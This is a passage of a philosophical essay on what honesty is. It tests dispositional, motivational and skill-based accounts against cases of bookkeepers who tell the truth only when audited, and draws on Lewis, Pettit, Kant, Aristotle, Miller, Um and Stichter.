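The obvious alternative is that a person is honest if she would tell the truth when nobody was watching. This distinguishes Ada from Ben. It also has the same form as an old account of dispositions, which Lewis calls the simple conditional analysis in *Finkish Dispositions*. On that analysis, a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. Lewis thought that the philosopher C. B. Martin had decisively refuted this analysis. The counterexamples involve wires and crockery, but closely similar cases arise with people.

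Temptation is the natural stimulus for honesty, but "she would tell the truth if tempted" is not enough to define it, because the same is true of Ben. With the auditor there, he would tell the truth however large the bonus. Lewis's styrofoam dish is a similar case. When someone strikes it, it makes a distinctive sound, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it, comes in and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but not in the way fragile things normally break. Lewis did not know whether to call it fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dish as a standard example of mimicking, because it evidently lacks the disposition to break when struck. Ben mimics honesty in a similar way, giving the response an honest person would give, but out of fear of dismissal.

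Unlike the dish, which plays no part in its own destruction, Ben notices the auditor and adjusts what he writes. He does contribute a disposition of his own, since a bookkeeper who ignored penalties would falsify figures even under an audit, but it is prudence rather than honesty. The firm's accounts are safe with Ben in the way that Willie is safe in the street in another example from *Finkish Dispositions*. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother who is neither. Lewis says that the disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother.

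Adding "and unwatched" to the conditional gives the right answer about Ben. The audit masks his willingness to lie, just as packing masks a glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking. Saying that Ben mimics honesty and saying that he has a masked disposition to be dishonest are two ways of describing the same facts. Ada's honesty is real and shows in her reports, so it is neither mimicked nor masked. The speaker in the watched-speaker case could be like either of them.

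A mask can also hide honesty. Suppose the auditor has left, and a gangster threatens to hurt Ada's son unless she understates the firm's takings. She does it. At that moment she would not tell the truth if unwatched, yet she hates what she is doing and would stop as soon as the threat ended. It seems wrong to say she has lost her honesty. *Finkish Dispositions* considers two ways to describe a similar case, a poison with an antidote. We can say the antidote masks the poison's disposition to kill, or we can define a poison as something that kills if taken without its antidote. Lewis suspected the choice might be only a matter of book-keeping. Similarly, we could say the threat masks Ada's honesty, or we could define honesty as a disposition to tell the truth when nobody is threatening one's children. Either way, someone has to decide which kinds of interference count.

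Unlike a mask, which leaves a disposition in place, a fink removes it at the moment of testing. Martin imagined a device that makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live as long as nobody touches it, but it never shocks anyone.

Ivy, another bookkeeper, may be a human example. She has worked under an audit for years and sincerely believes it is her duty to report accurately. When the firm cancels the audit, she takes this as a sign that it no longer minds inaccurate reports, and concludes that she is free to write what she likes. Her case raises the question of whether she was honest while the audit was in place.

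Lewis's revised analysis suggests that she was. Slightly simplified, the analysis is that a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. For the glass, that property might be its molecular structure, and for Ivy it would be her sense of duty. If she kept it after the auditor left, it would lead her to tell the truth, so she counts as honest until the day the audit ends.

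This seems too generous. The revised analysis is most convincing when the fink is external, as in the story in *Finkish Dispositions* of a sorcerer who will cast a protective spell on a glass if anyone strikes it. The glass is a duplicate of others from the same production line, so it must be as fragile as they are. Likewise, if a hypnotist were waiting to strip Ada of her scruples as soon as the auditor left, she would still be honest today. Ivy, however, loses her standard because of what she herself thinks the monitoring was for. Sungho Choi argues that an object is not fragile if its own make-up would remove the relevant structure when something struck it, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who disagree. Even if Choi is wrong about glasses, his verdict fits Ivy better than Lewis's. Her standard was always closer to "tell the truth while the firm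 insists on it" than to "tell the truth", even if she would have been surprised to hear this.

A fink can also give someone a disposition they lack. Suppose Jack cares only about his bonus and spends his days looking for gaps in the audit. If the firm cancelled the audit, being trusted would move him so much that he would start to care about accuracy. So he would tell the truth if unwatched, even though he is not honest now.

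So an honest person need not be someone who would tell the truth if unwatched, as Ada and the gangster show, and Jack shows that someone who would do so need not be honest. The test is still a good rule of thumb. Lewis says much the same about fragile glasses, which mostly do break when struck.

### Counting possible cases

One repair is to consider many hypothetical cases instead of one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which the stimulus occurs. Each case specifies everything causally relevant. On this proposal, an honest person would tell the truth in a suitable proportion of possible temptations. Gangsters and hypnotists appear in few of these cases, so they make little difference to the result. An isolated weakness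 also makes little difference. A sturdy concrete block is not fragile just because it would break if it landed on one corner at exactly the wrong angle. Similarly, a bookkeeper who would lie only about her age is not dishonest for that reason alone.

The proposal is a kind of rate view that counts possible temptations instead of actual statements. Like the original rate view, it rightly allows that honesty comes in degrees, that it does not require perfection, and that a single lie does not settle whether someone is honest. It also rightly considers what someone would do unwatched, because it counts unwatched cases whether or not they ever happen. Ben would lie in nearly all the unwatched cases where he stood to gain.

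But there are infinitely many cases, and it is hard to say what a proportion of them means or how much weight each should have. The weights matter a great deal for honesty. If likelier cases weigh more and the firm's audit is permanent, unwatched cases will weigh almost nothing and Ben will count as honest.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason not to weigh the cases by likelihood. In his 2015 book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, he distinguishes thin benefits, such as being told the truth, from rich goods, such as another person's honesty. Someone gives you her honesty only if she tells you the truth and would still have told it if the circumstances had differed in a range of ways. Pettit holds that love and respect have the same structure. A spouse whose care would end with your first illness is not giving you love, even if you never fall ill. The University of Oxford's *Making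 Good 1*, an abstract of a lecture on the same theme, adds that the good of honesty depends on the virtuous disposition and not just on what the person does.

Paul Hurley's review of Pettit's book, *The Robust Demands of the Good*, explains how Pettit would compare an honest person with an opportunist when both tell you the truth. They perform the same act, and it is the right one. But Pettit's notion of an action includes the disposition behind it, so their actions differ, and only the honest person's is good. Ada's reports and Ben's are the same acts. The firm got what it needed from both of them, and in that respect the rate view is correct. But the firm has no assurance that Ben would have told the truth if it had suited him to lie undetected.

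The firm should care about that even if the auditor never leaves because, according to Pettit, people want different things from nature than from each other. People accept vaccination because it is enough for them that a virus is unlikely to harm them. But when another person might choose to harm them, they also want protection against that choice, however improbable it is. An honest person provides some of this protection because she doesn't work out, each time she speaks, whether a lie would benefit her, whereas Ben does and has so far always concluded that it wouldn't benefit him.

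One could reply that Ada is free to abandon her honesty, so the firm still depends on her will. Pettit accepts that dispositions may not last, but he claims that while Ada has hers, it keeps her from considering certain options. This is weaker security than his talk of protection might suggest. A firm that wanted only to avoid false accounts might reasonably prefer Ben with a permanent auditor to Ada without one. Pettit explains why people value honesty in each other better than he explains why a firm should pay for it.

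### How far does honesty have to reach?

Nobody tells the truth in every possible circumstance, so Pettit counts only those that meet three conditions. First, something must call for the truth, such as another person's need for information, so an honest person need not announce facts for no reason. Second, there must be no weightier reason against telling it. Third, the speaker must still have the disposition to tell the truth and be able to act on it.

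The last condition needs a limit, because it could excuse Ivy. She loses the disposition when the audit ends, so her later lies would not count against her earlier honesty. Without a limit, honesty would only mean telling the truth except when one is no longer disposed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry about glasses: if "other things being equal" excludes everything that might stop a struck glass from breaking, the claim that the glass would break becomes empty. Excusing only losses that come from outside the person's own values, such as those caused by an illness or the hypnotist, would help.

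Honesty is easiest to judge when the gain from lying is small. Someone who would falsify an expense claim for the price of lunch is not honest, even if he has never had an expense claim to make, because he would resist only the smallest temptations.

Large bribes are a harder case, but they do not excuse a lie. The reasons that excuse a lie have to be ones that people who care about honesty would accept, and personal profit is not one of them, however large. If it were, Ben's bonus might excuse him too, and the theory would lose its point. A bookkeeper who falsifies the accounts for ten million has therefore failed in honesty, though people may sympathise with her. It does not follow that she was dishonest all along, and the same is true of Dora, who would lie for 10,000.

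It is better to say how far a person's honesty extends than to insist on classing them as honest or not. If the standard for honesty depended on the sums people commonly handle in their job, Dora could stop being honest by moving to a department that handles larger sums, although she hadn't changed. The same mistake made Fay and Gus look alike.

We can sometimes compare two people's honesty by the range of situations in which each would tell the truth. If Ada would tell the truth wherever Dora would, and in some other cases too, then Ada is more honest than Dora. Often the ranges overlap but neither contains the other. One man might refuse any bribe but lie to avoid embarrassment, while his colleague admits every mistake but would take a large enough bribe. There may be no fact about which of them is more honest. Whether people's conduct is usually this uneven is an empirical question.

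Threats to life are different because they can give someone a good reason to lie. Most people think it is permissible to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. On Pettit's account, someone who does so has not fallen short in honesty, because they had a weightier reason to lie. The same is true of Ada when the gangster threatens her son. Her case differs from the ten-million bribe because she is excused by the kind of reason she has, not by the size of the incentive.

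Some cases fall in between. Suppose the bribe for falsifying accounts would pay for an operation the bookkeeper's daughter needs to survive. Pettit leaves judgements like this partly to a community's shared understanding of what honesty demands, and communities may well disagree. The boundary of honesty is therefore vague, but Ben's position is still clear, because his temptations are bonuses and no one's life depends on them.

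Someone might tell the truth in every situation and still not be honest. Hurley imagines a stranger who has been permanently conditioned, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to do him favours more reliably than his friends do. He might value the favours, but he would not think he had gained a friend. A similar procedure could produce a bookkeeper who feels violently sick whenever she starts to write a false figure, with or without an auditor, and no bribe is large enough to overcome the sickness. She would tell the truth in every case that Pettit's conditions cover. If she is not honest, the explanation must lie in why she tells the truth rather than in anything she would say.

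## Does it matter why someone tells the truth?

A bookkeeper might never falsify an account, whatever anyone offers her, because she feels sick whenever she starts to write a false figure. Anyone who hesitates to call her honest must think honest people tell the truth for a particular sort of reason. Many philosophers share this view, but they disagree about which reasons qualify.

### The shopkeeper's fair prices

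The standard example of doing the right thing for the wrong reason is the shopkeeper in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), who charges everyone the same price, so a child can buy from him as safely as an adult (4:397). He could overcharge inexperienced customers, but he keeps his prices fair because a reputation for fairness is good for business in a busy trade. Kant agrees that the shopkeeper serves people honestly. But the shopkeeper acts neither from duty nor from affection for his customers, so Kant denies that his conduct has moral worth, the value an action has when someone does it because it is right.

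In his preface, Kant writes that to be morally good, a person must not only conform to the moral law but also act for its sake (4:390). Otherwise he conforms only by luck, since a motive unrelated to morality will sometimes lead to right actions and sometimes to wrong ones. Barbara Herman developed this thought in a 1981 paper, *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty*. The desire for profit leads to fair prices only where fair prices are profitable, so the shopkeeper does right by accident, even if predictably. Herman thinks kind feelings have the same problem. Someone moved to help a stranger struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night may be assisting a thief.

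The complaint that the shopkeeper's honesty is an accident could mean that it isn't robust, because he would have cheated if cheating had been profitable. Or it could mean that the rightness of fair prices has nothing to do with why he charges them. Suppose fair dealing would be the most profitable policy in any market he could find himself in. He would then never cheat, but he still wouldn't care whether his prices were fair. Only the second complaint would apply to him, and the same is true of the bookkeeper with the sickness.

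Herman does not require pure motives. A shopkeeper may like his customers and enjoy his profits, but his fair prices can still have moral worth if he charges them because he thinks it right. Likewise, being glad to keep her job does not count against Ada.

### Should honesty be a struggle?

Kant's examples can give the impression that a good person has to fight the desire to do wrong. The philosopher David Velleman contrasts a shopkeeper who gives correct change to attract customers with one who would prefer to shortchange them but doesn't, solely because it is forbidden. For Kant, the reluctant shopkeeper's action has moral worth. Kant holds that doing one's duty has a special value when one doesn't want to do it, which Velleman calls one of the most puzzling claims in the *Groundwork*.

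Aristotle would not have thought so highly of the reluctant shopkeeper. In Book II, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that doing just acts does not make someone just unless she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging character. Similarly, he says, someone who writes something grammatical by luck, or because another person told him what to write, is not yet a grammarian. Ben knows that his reports are accurate and chooses to make them so, but he does it for the sake of his job, so he fails the second condition.

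In Book VII, Aristotle separates virtue from self-control. A self-controlled person has strong bad desires and acts against them because he thinks he should, while a virtuous person does not have them. The reluctant shopkeeper is therefore self-controlled at best. Miller's *Motivation and the Virtue of Honesty* (2020) cites an example from Rosalind Hursthouse, a modern follower of Aristotle, who imagines seeing someone drop a full purse. If she has to overcome a strong temptation to keep it, she says, she is less than thoroughly honest and morally inferior to someone who hurries to return it without a thought of keeping it. Miller's own definition of honesty likewise excludes anyone with a significant non-virtuous motive for distorting the facts.

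This may be too harsh on people in difficult circumstances. Philippa Foot, in *Virtues and Vices* (1978), suggests asking why the honest act is hard. If the purse is hard to return because the finder is poor, returning it shows more honesty than it would in a rich person. If it is hard because she often wants to take other people's things, her difficulty shows that she is not entirely honest. Eric, who asked for an audit because he gives in to the temptation of a bonus, is not entirely honest for the second reason. A bookkeeper who badly wants the ten million because her daughter needs an operation may be just as tempted without being any less honest for it.

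Kant and Aristotle also disagree less than they seem to, because Kant mainly assesses the action and Aristotle the person. One can admire the reluctant shopkeeper's effort to be honest and still hope that honesty becomes easier for him.

### What does an honest person care about?

Aristotle's virtuous person chooses honest acts for their own sake, but this leaves open what she values about them. The philosopher Alan Wilson proposed in 2018 that honesty centrally involves a deep motivation to avoid deception. His account has the advantage of covering true but misleading answers as well as lies. Sungwoo Um objects in *Honesty* (2023) that people can want to avoid deception for bad reasons. His example is a merchant who never deceives her customers because she believes honesty will maximise her profits.

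Wilson has a fairly good answer to this if a deep motivation is one that does not serve some further goal. The merchant's deep motivation is profit, and she would stop avoiding deception if honesty no longer paid. But Um also mentions a boy whose mother brought him up so strictly that he became obsessed with not lying. He is not trying to gain anything by telling the truth, yet it is still hard to see his truthfulness as morally praiseworthy.

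Another possibility is that honest people care about the truth. Robert Roberts, who wrote a study of honesty with Ryan West in 2020, defined it in a later talk as "circumspect concern for truth in communication", according to the Oxford Pastorate's *The Virtue of Honesty*. The concern is circumspect because care for other people keeps the honest person from blurting out every truth she knows. Roberts also thinks that honesty includes justice, in the sense of giving people what they deserve, and draws on other virtues. Humility removes some of the motives for lying, and courage, patience and self-control help people resist the rest. He seems more willing than Hursthouse to allow that an honest person may have to struggle.

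Um accepts that a concern for truth may be the basis of intellectual honesty, but he thinks that moral honesty is a way of treating the person one is talking to. A historian could, for example, love the truth so much that she lies to an archivist to get access to some sealed letters. Roberts could deny that she is honest because her concern for truth does not extend to what she tells the archivist. But the natural explanation of why her lie was wrong is that it wronged him, not that it added a false belief to the world.

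Miller thinks many different motives are compatible with honesty, and in Templeton Ideas he lists love, justice, friendship, duty and honesty itself. Suppose someone tells the truth about his past business failures when it would have been much easier to lie. Miller would accept "He deserved to hear the truth", "I don't lie to my friends" or "It would not have been honest" as his reason. He rules out all self-interested reasons.

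Um objects that Miller's view makes it hard to distinguish honesty from other virtues. In his example, Jim has heard that Wayne is planning to assault Julie, and when she asks, he tells her because he is worried about her. This is good, but Um classes it as benevolence. If Jim told the truth only out of concern for her well-being, he would deceive her whenever he thought that would be better for her. Even then, an honest person would see a reason not to deceive her and would have to weigh it against the kindness of the lie. Um also thinks that Miller's list gives teachers little help, since children who are told to be truthful out of kindness or fairness may not learn why honesty matters in its own right.

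Um proposes that an honest person acts out of respect for the other person's right not to be deceived. In Um's example, Mola asks his friend Anya what the capital of Chile is. She says Santiago, although neither of them will gain anything from the answer and she could easily have made something up. Um thinks that Anya, if she is honest, is respecting Mola's claim against people who would interfere with his attempts to find out about the world. She need not have this in mind when she speaks, as long as it is her underlying reason.

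This right is weaker than a right to know, because people can usually respect it by not saying anything misleading. But silence can violate it when someone has good reason to expect to be told. Um borrows a case from the philosopher P. Quinn White, in which Claudia has cancer and does not tell her wife. Her wife can reasonably take the silence to mean Claudia is well, so on Um's view Claudia deceives her. The right also depends on the relationship and the topic, so Um can agree with Miller that hiding an affair is dishonest towards a wife but not towards a casual acquaintance. People can also forfeit the right, as the murderer does when he asks where his victim is hiding, so Um thinks lying to him is not even dishonest.

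Miller can answer the objection about Jim, because his definition requires motives that are strong and robust enough to cover dealings with everyone, and concern for Julie's well-being would not be enough. But someone might have several motives that together cover everyone, telling her friends the truth out of love, her customers out of fairness and everyone else out of duty. Um would call her honest to some degree, though not fully. If her motives cover every case, it is hard to see what she lacks, especially if one of them is the thought that lying would be dishonest.

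Um rejects that thought as the honest person's basic reason because it does not explain what is good about being honest. It is fair to expect that explanation from a theory of honesty, but perhaps not from an honest person, who may have no theory. Um's account is also difficult to apply, because a speaker has to judge who has a right not to be deceived about what, and someone who wants to lie will often find it easy to persuade himself that his listener has no such right. Um limits this problem by giving everyone a general right by default, but the exceptions matter a great deal.

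Despite these disagreements, Miller and Um both reject the shopkeeper's motive. Both also allow that an honest person may refuse to say something because it would deceive the listener, whether or not she would lose anything by the deception.

### A watcher in the mind

A harder case for these accounts is Kate, who would tell the truth even without auditors, cameras or gossiping neighbours, because she believes that God hears everything she says and will punish her for every lie. Her truthfulness is compliance whether or not God exists. Miller would not count her as virtuously honest, since he treats avoiding punishment and earning rewards in the afterlife as self-interested motives.

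Some religious motives differ from Kate's. In Literary Hub's interview *Christian B. Miller on The Honesty Crisis*, Miller accepts dutiful motives and includes "because I've been commanded to do it" among them. To find out which motive Kate has, we could imagine that she comes to believe that God forgives all lies and punishes nobody. She would start to lie when it benefits her if she was only afraid of punishment, but she would keep telling the truth if she was obeying a command.

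However, obedience may not count as an honest motive. Someone who tells the truth only because an authority commands it would also deceive people if the authority commanded that. Ivy was obedient in this way, since she thought it her duty to report accurately for as long as her firm insisted. On Um's account, a believer who tells the truth only because God commands it respects God but may have no particular respect for the people she talks to. Many believers think God forbids lying because it wrongs people. They have a better claim to be honest because they care about what the command is meant to protect.

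Kant worried about a situation like Kate's. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines that people could see God and eternity as clearly as they see the physical world. He argues that they would avoid breaking the moral law, but would do right mostly from fear, occasionally from hope and never from duty, like puppets that gesture well but have no life in them. The claim that they would never act from duty seems too strong. Ada is certain that the auditor will catch any false figure, and she still has her own reasons for not writing one. A believer could be equally certain of God's punishment and never need the threat to act rightly.

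Now suppose Kate loses her faith but not her dread. She no longer thinks anyone is listening, but her heart pounds whenever she considers lying, and she tells the truth to make it stop. Sigmund Freud thought something like this happens to everyone. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), he says that children at first fear only that their parents will find them out. Later they internalize their parents' authority as what he calls the super-ego, and they cannot hide even their wishes from it.

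This internal watcher can still be an external constraint, because Kate's dread may be outside her own values even though it is inside her head. Whether it is depends on how she regards it. Suppose a doctor offers her a pill that would remove the dread and change nothing else. If she takes it and begins to lie, the dread had been constraining her as an auditor would. If she takes it and still tells the truth, the dread was only an unpleasant accompaniment to her honesty. If she refuses it because she is afraid of what she would say without it, she is like Eric, and the dread helps her keep to a standard she already holds.

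We can also use the pill to test Miller's claim that Ellen, who behaves well to impress her peers, would be no better if she did it to avoid guilt. Suppose guilt is her motive, and the doctor offers her a pill that would stop her feeling guilty about one profitable lie. If this removes her only objection to the lie, Miller is right that she was mainly looking after herself. If she objects that she would still be deceiving someone, her guilt comes from caring about honesty.

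### Compulsion and pride

Leo is an adult version of Um's obsessive boy. He cannot bring himself to say anything false, though he does not fear God or anyone else. If his obsession is only with false statements, he may not behave honestly, because he could mislead his wife with true ones, as Smith did.

If Leo is instead obsessed with never misleading anybody, different problems arise. He would tell the murderer where the victim is hiding. He would also give a terrorist the password to the cockpit, which is Um's example of being "too honest". He might resemble Thomas, a character in Miller's essay for Prospect, who is asked in a lift how his day is going and answers with what he had for breakfast and how often he has been to the bathroom. Leo's motive affects what he says, because no circumstances would lead him to keep quiet.

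To remove that difference, we can imagine that Leo's compulsion lapses whenever an honest person would stay silent or lie. He then says what Ada would say in every possible situation, but he still does not care about anyone he talks to. His upbringing caused his compulsion, but Ada's presumably caused her scruples too, so that does not set them apart. They differ in what they respond to. If Ada accidentally misled a colleague, she would want to put it right for the colleague's sake, while Leo would want to do so in order to stop thinking about it.

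If Wilson requires only a lasting desire to avoid deception that serves no further purpose, it seems he must count Leo as honest. Miller and Um do not, because Leo has none of the motives on Miller's list and no respect for anyone's rights. This is a good reason to prefer their accounts. It also explains our doubts about the bookkeeper with the sickness, who is like Leo except that her body keeps her from deceiving.

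Um thinks that wanting to be an honest person is "too self-regarding" to be an honest person's main motive for telling the truth. Similarly, a benevolent person helps people because they need help, not in order to be benevolent. But Um allows that someone who is not yet honest may reasonably tell the truth to become honest. Miller is more lenient. In a note in *Motivation and the Virtue of Honesty*, he writes that wanting to be or become honest could be morally admirable, but that wanting to think of oneself as honest is an importantly different desire.

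Maya may have either of these desires, or she may just want a perfect record. Suppose she is telling friends about her record when she remembers lying to a teacher many years ago. If she wants to be honest, she has a reason to admit it. If she wants to think of herself as honest, she has a reason to decide it was a misunderstanding. And if she wants people to keep admiring her record, she has a reason to mislead her friends by saying nothing, even though the same pride has kept her truthful until now.

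Pride in a perfect record is also fragile. Once Maya knows she has lied, she has no perfect record left to protect, and a second lie may be much easier. After a first lie, Ada would still have the same reason not to tell another.

### Is honesty good only for its effects?

Some philosophers would say that none of this should count against Leo. In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), Julia Driver argues that a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces good consequences, and need not involve good motives. Her best-known example is modesty. She thinks modest people underestimate their own worth, but that modesty is still a virtue because it reduces the envy and rivalry that arise when people rank themselves against each other. If she is right, Aristotle was wrong to require all virtuous people to know what they are doing and choose it for its own sake.

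The same reasoning seems to apply to truthfulness. People need accurate information from each other, and Leo provides it as reliably as Ada does. Driver can also explain why people care about motives, since those who mean well usually do more good. On this view, it would be a mistake to still demand good motives from someone whose behaviour is already as good as it could be.

One reply is that the effects of a trait depend too much on the surroundings. Ben's fear of dismissal reliably produces accurate accounts in a firm with a permanent auditor, so Driver might have to call it a virtue there. But she could answer that fear of penalties does not have good effects in general, since it produces honest reports only where someone punishes dishonest ones. Another reply is that people with the wrong motives will eventually lie. That is true of Ben and the merchant but not of Leo, and anyone who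 makes this reply already values motives for their effects.

A more promising reply draws on Pettit's point that people value each other's honesty and not only the true statements it produces. A customer might discover that Leo told her the truth about a car for the same reason that he checks his stove five times before leaving the house. She still had the information she needed to choose a car. But if she had thought he was being honest out of respect for her, she was mistaken, and she might reasonably mind. Driver could count her disappointment as a bad effect, but that is harder if she never finds out. Some consequentialists would say that nothing is missing in that case, and the argument probably won't persuade anyone who is sure of that.

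However, we can accept much of Driver's theory and still say that Leo is not honest. She is explaining what makes a trait a virtue, which is a separate question from what the trait is. She describes modesty as a state of mind, the modest person's low estimate of herself, and then appeals to its effects to explain why it is good. She could treat honesty the same way. It might consist partly in caring about not deceiving people, and be a virtue because people who care about this do so much good. Leo would then have a different and very useful trait, perhaps even a virtue, and his customers would not need to care which trait he had.

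## Is honesty a skill?

People who care about not deceiving anyone can still mislead people by accident. Suppose Nora, a new bookkeeper, reports that the firm's sales rose by 20% in March. The figure is correct, but most of the rise came from one customer who was stocking up before closing down. Her manager assumes that business is improving and orders more stock. Ada would have guessed how he would read the figure and added a sentence about the customer. Nora was not dishonest, since she did not mean to mislead him. But she lacked an ability that Ada has, and she could presumably learn it.

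A moral skill is a learned ability to recognise and do what a moral value requires in new situations. The idea that virtues are skills, or at least resemble them, is ancient. Dougherty's *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy* (2020) cites the passage in Plato's *Gorgias* where Callicles teases Socrates for always talking about cobblers, fullers, cooks and doctors.

### Virtue as something people practise

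The philosopher Julia Annas defends a modern version of the idea that virtue is like a skill. In her book *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), she compares becoming virtuous with learning tennis or the piano. Stonestreet's review, also titled *Intelligent Virtue*, picks out two features that Annas thinks virtue shares with such skills: the need to learn from people who already have the skill, and what Annas calls the drive to aspire. A learner has to understand the reasons for what her teachers do, because otherwise she can't decide correctly in a situation they never showed her. With practice she stops having to deliberate, though she could still explain her decision afterwards.

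Nora's manager might give her a rule to mention any customer who accounts for more than a tenth of sales. The rule would have prevented the mistake in March, but it won't help in April, when sales seem to rise only because the firm has started recording orders a week earlier. If Nora understands that the rule is there to stop readers from drawing a false conclusion, she can work out for herself that she should mention the recording change too.

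Annas's earlier work set a higher standard. According to Stichter's *Ethical Expertise* (2007), she required that a genuine skill be teachable, that experts grasp principles unifying its whole field, and that they be able to explain and justify what they do. Annas anticipated the objection that someone might learn plumbing by watching "old Joe over there". She accepted that many skills don't meet her conditions, and said it was enough if some did. Stichter complains that medicine is the only example she gives. He prefers Aristotle's view, as he reads it, that people acquire skills mainly through experience. That view suits honesty better. Many people can tell that an answer would mislead without being able to say why, and it would be odd to think them less honest than a philosopher who can.

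Stichter makes a stronger claim than Annas. In *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue* (2015), he argues that virtues simply are the skills that deal with morality. He draws on psychological research into expertise, which suggests that becoming an expert takes about ten years or 10,000 hours of practice. Most people reach an acceptable level and then stop improving, even as they gain experience. Those who become experts keep attempting things they can't yet do and look for feedback on their errors.

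People get less feedback on their honesty than on their tennis. A tennis player sees the ball go out, but Nora may never find out that her manager misunderstood her. People who have been misled usually don't know it, so they can't complain. Someone could therefore talk to people every day for forty years without getting much better at not misleading them.

### What an honest speaker has to learn

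Nora's first lesson is to notice when true words will mislead. She has to predict what her reader will infer, which depends on what he already believes and what he wants the report for. Sometimes she has to simplify. *Notes on Honesty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions physics teachers who knowingly tell beginners things that are not quite true, because the whole truth is too complicated. Good teachers tell the class that they are simplifying and know which simplifications will cause trouble later. If they qualified every sentence, the class would learn very little.

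A speaker also has to judge what to volunteer, since knowing how to inform people includes knowing what to leave out. Thomas, Miller's man in the lift who gives far too full an answer, is entirely truthful but lacks this judgement. His failing looks more like a lack of tact than a lack of honesty, since he deceives nobody. But suppose a colleague asks Thomas whether the lift is safe, and he lists forty facts about it, the thirty-first being that a cable is fraying. She stops listening after ten and gets in, believing the lift is safe even though he has told her everything.

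The opposite mistake is to withhold too much. In *Honesty and Discretion*, White (2022) asks what people should be truthful about and why, and says that rival ethical theories differ largely in how they answer. In a case Um borrows from White, Claudia misleads her wife by keeping quiet about her cancer, but the same silence would not mislead the man who services her boiler. She therefore can't rely on a rule about disclosing illnesses, and has to know what each person is entitled to expect from her. If White is right about the theories, people will disagree about some of these entitlements, whereas tennis players agree on what counts as winning a point.

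Stating uncertainty accurately is a more technical ability. Suppose Nora tells her manager that each of 100 customers is 70% likely to pay. About 70 of them should then pay. If only 50 do, she has misled him about how much to rely on her forecasts, even though she sincerely believed each one. This is one part of honest communication where feedback is easy to get, because the customers eventually pay or don't.

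Telling hard truths takes a different sort of practice. Henry Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics* that most people would readily lie to an invalid if this seemed the only way to hide facts that might cause a dangerous shock. An inexperienced visitor may well think lying is the only way. A good nurse probably knows several others, such as asking what the patient wants to hear about today, or giving the news in stages. Stichter borrows a similar contrast from Rosalind Hursthouse. When a child is being swept down a river, a well-intentioned person jumps straight in and can't catch up, while a wiser one runs along the bank and jumps in ahead of the child. Both want equally to save the child. Likewise, two visitors may be equally reluctant to lie, but the more skilful one will less often think she has to.

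Keeping a confidence without deceiving anyone takes planning. Suppose a colleague has told Ada in confidence that he is leaving, and the manager asks her whether anyone is thinking of going. "Not that I know of" would be a lie. "I can't discuss that" would give the secret away if she normally answers such questions freely. Ada can protect her colleague without lying only if she has always declined to talk about other people's plans, including when they had none.

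### The best liar in Greece

Almost everything on this list would also help a liar. Smith was able to deceive his wife with a true sentence because he knew exactly what she would infer from it. Stichter makes the same point about generosity, which involves noticing what people need. Some psychopaths are good at that too, and use it to take advantage of people.

Plato's *Hippias Minor* turns this into a paradox. Hippias, a travelling teacher, says that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus a liar, and that these are two different sorts of men. Socrates asks him to imagine being asked what three times seven hundred is (366–367). Hippias is an expert at arithmetic, so he is better able than anyone to give the right answer. He is also the most reliable liar on the subject, because an ignorant man who tried to lie might give the right answer by accident. Since the same person is best able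 to speak both truly and falsely about arithmetic, Socrates concludes that the truthful man and the liar are the same.

Socrates then compares two slow runners (373–376). One runs slowly on purpose and the other can't go any faster, and the first is the better runner. If justice is also a kind of ability or knowledge, someone who does wrong on purpose must be better than someone who does it unwillingly. Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates says he can't either.

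Aristotle thought the argument confused being able to lie with being a liar. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1127b), he says that choice, not capacity, makes someone a boaster. In the *Metaphysics* (1025a), he rejects the comparison between doing wrong on purpose and limping on purpose. A man who limps on purpose seems better off than one who can't help it, but only because he is pretending to be lame. If he deliberately made himself lame, he would be worse off, and Aristotle thinks the same is true of character.

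This deals with the paradox, but it leaves an objection to calling honesty a skill. Aristotle says that deliberate mistakes are better than involuntary ones in a skill, but worse in virtue (1140b). Philippa Foot revived the point in *Virtues and Vices*. A teacher who misspells a word to illustrate a common error can defend her spelling by saying that she did it deliberately. If honesty were a skill, it seems that a man who told a lie could defend his honesty in the same way, but he can't.

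### Judging the player as well as the play

Stichter accepts these judgements but thinks they compare the wrong things. A chess master who throws a game for a betting syndicate has lost none of her skill, but her conduct counts against her if we assess her as a player and not just the moves she can make. The philosopher Gary Watson similarly distinguishes being good at tennis from being a good tennis player, which also takes commitment to the game. Stichter's clearest example is a surgeon who expertly performs operations that her patients don't need, because they pay well. Her technique may be faultless, but she is a bad doctor. Likewise, Ben knows how to write an accurate report but would be a bad bookkeeper without the audit.

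Stichter admits one difference between virtues and other skills. The aim of a skill is essentially fixed, and an expert need not ask whether it is worth pursuing. A torturer, for example, could be highly skilled and fully committed to the demands of torture. Virtue also requires practical wisdom, the knowledge of what is good and bad for people and how different activities fit into a good life. Stichter thinks this shows only that not every skill is a virtue. Virtues could still be skills that need wisdom because they concern morality.

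Dougherty raises two problems for the reply to Foot. First, skilled people may lack commitment even if we can assess them for it. Second, we can't always assess them for it. A retired doctor may have kept all her skill, but nobody can fault her for not treating patients. Dougherty concludes that the demand for commitment comes from a person's role, not her skill. Someone who occupies a role has a continuing task within some practice. To occupy it well, she needs the relevant skill and must reliably perform the task, and in some roles she must also value the practice for its own sake. Dougherty thinks that if Serena Williams won Wimbledon and then said she cared only about the prize money, she would fall short of the ideal tennis player, however well she had played.

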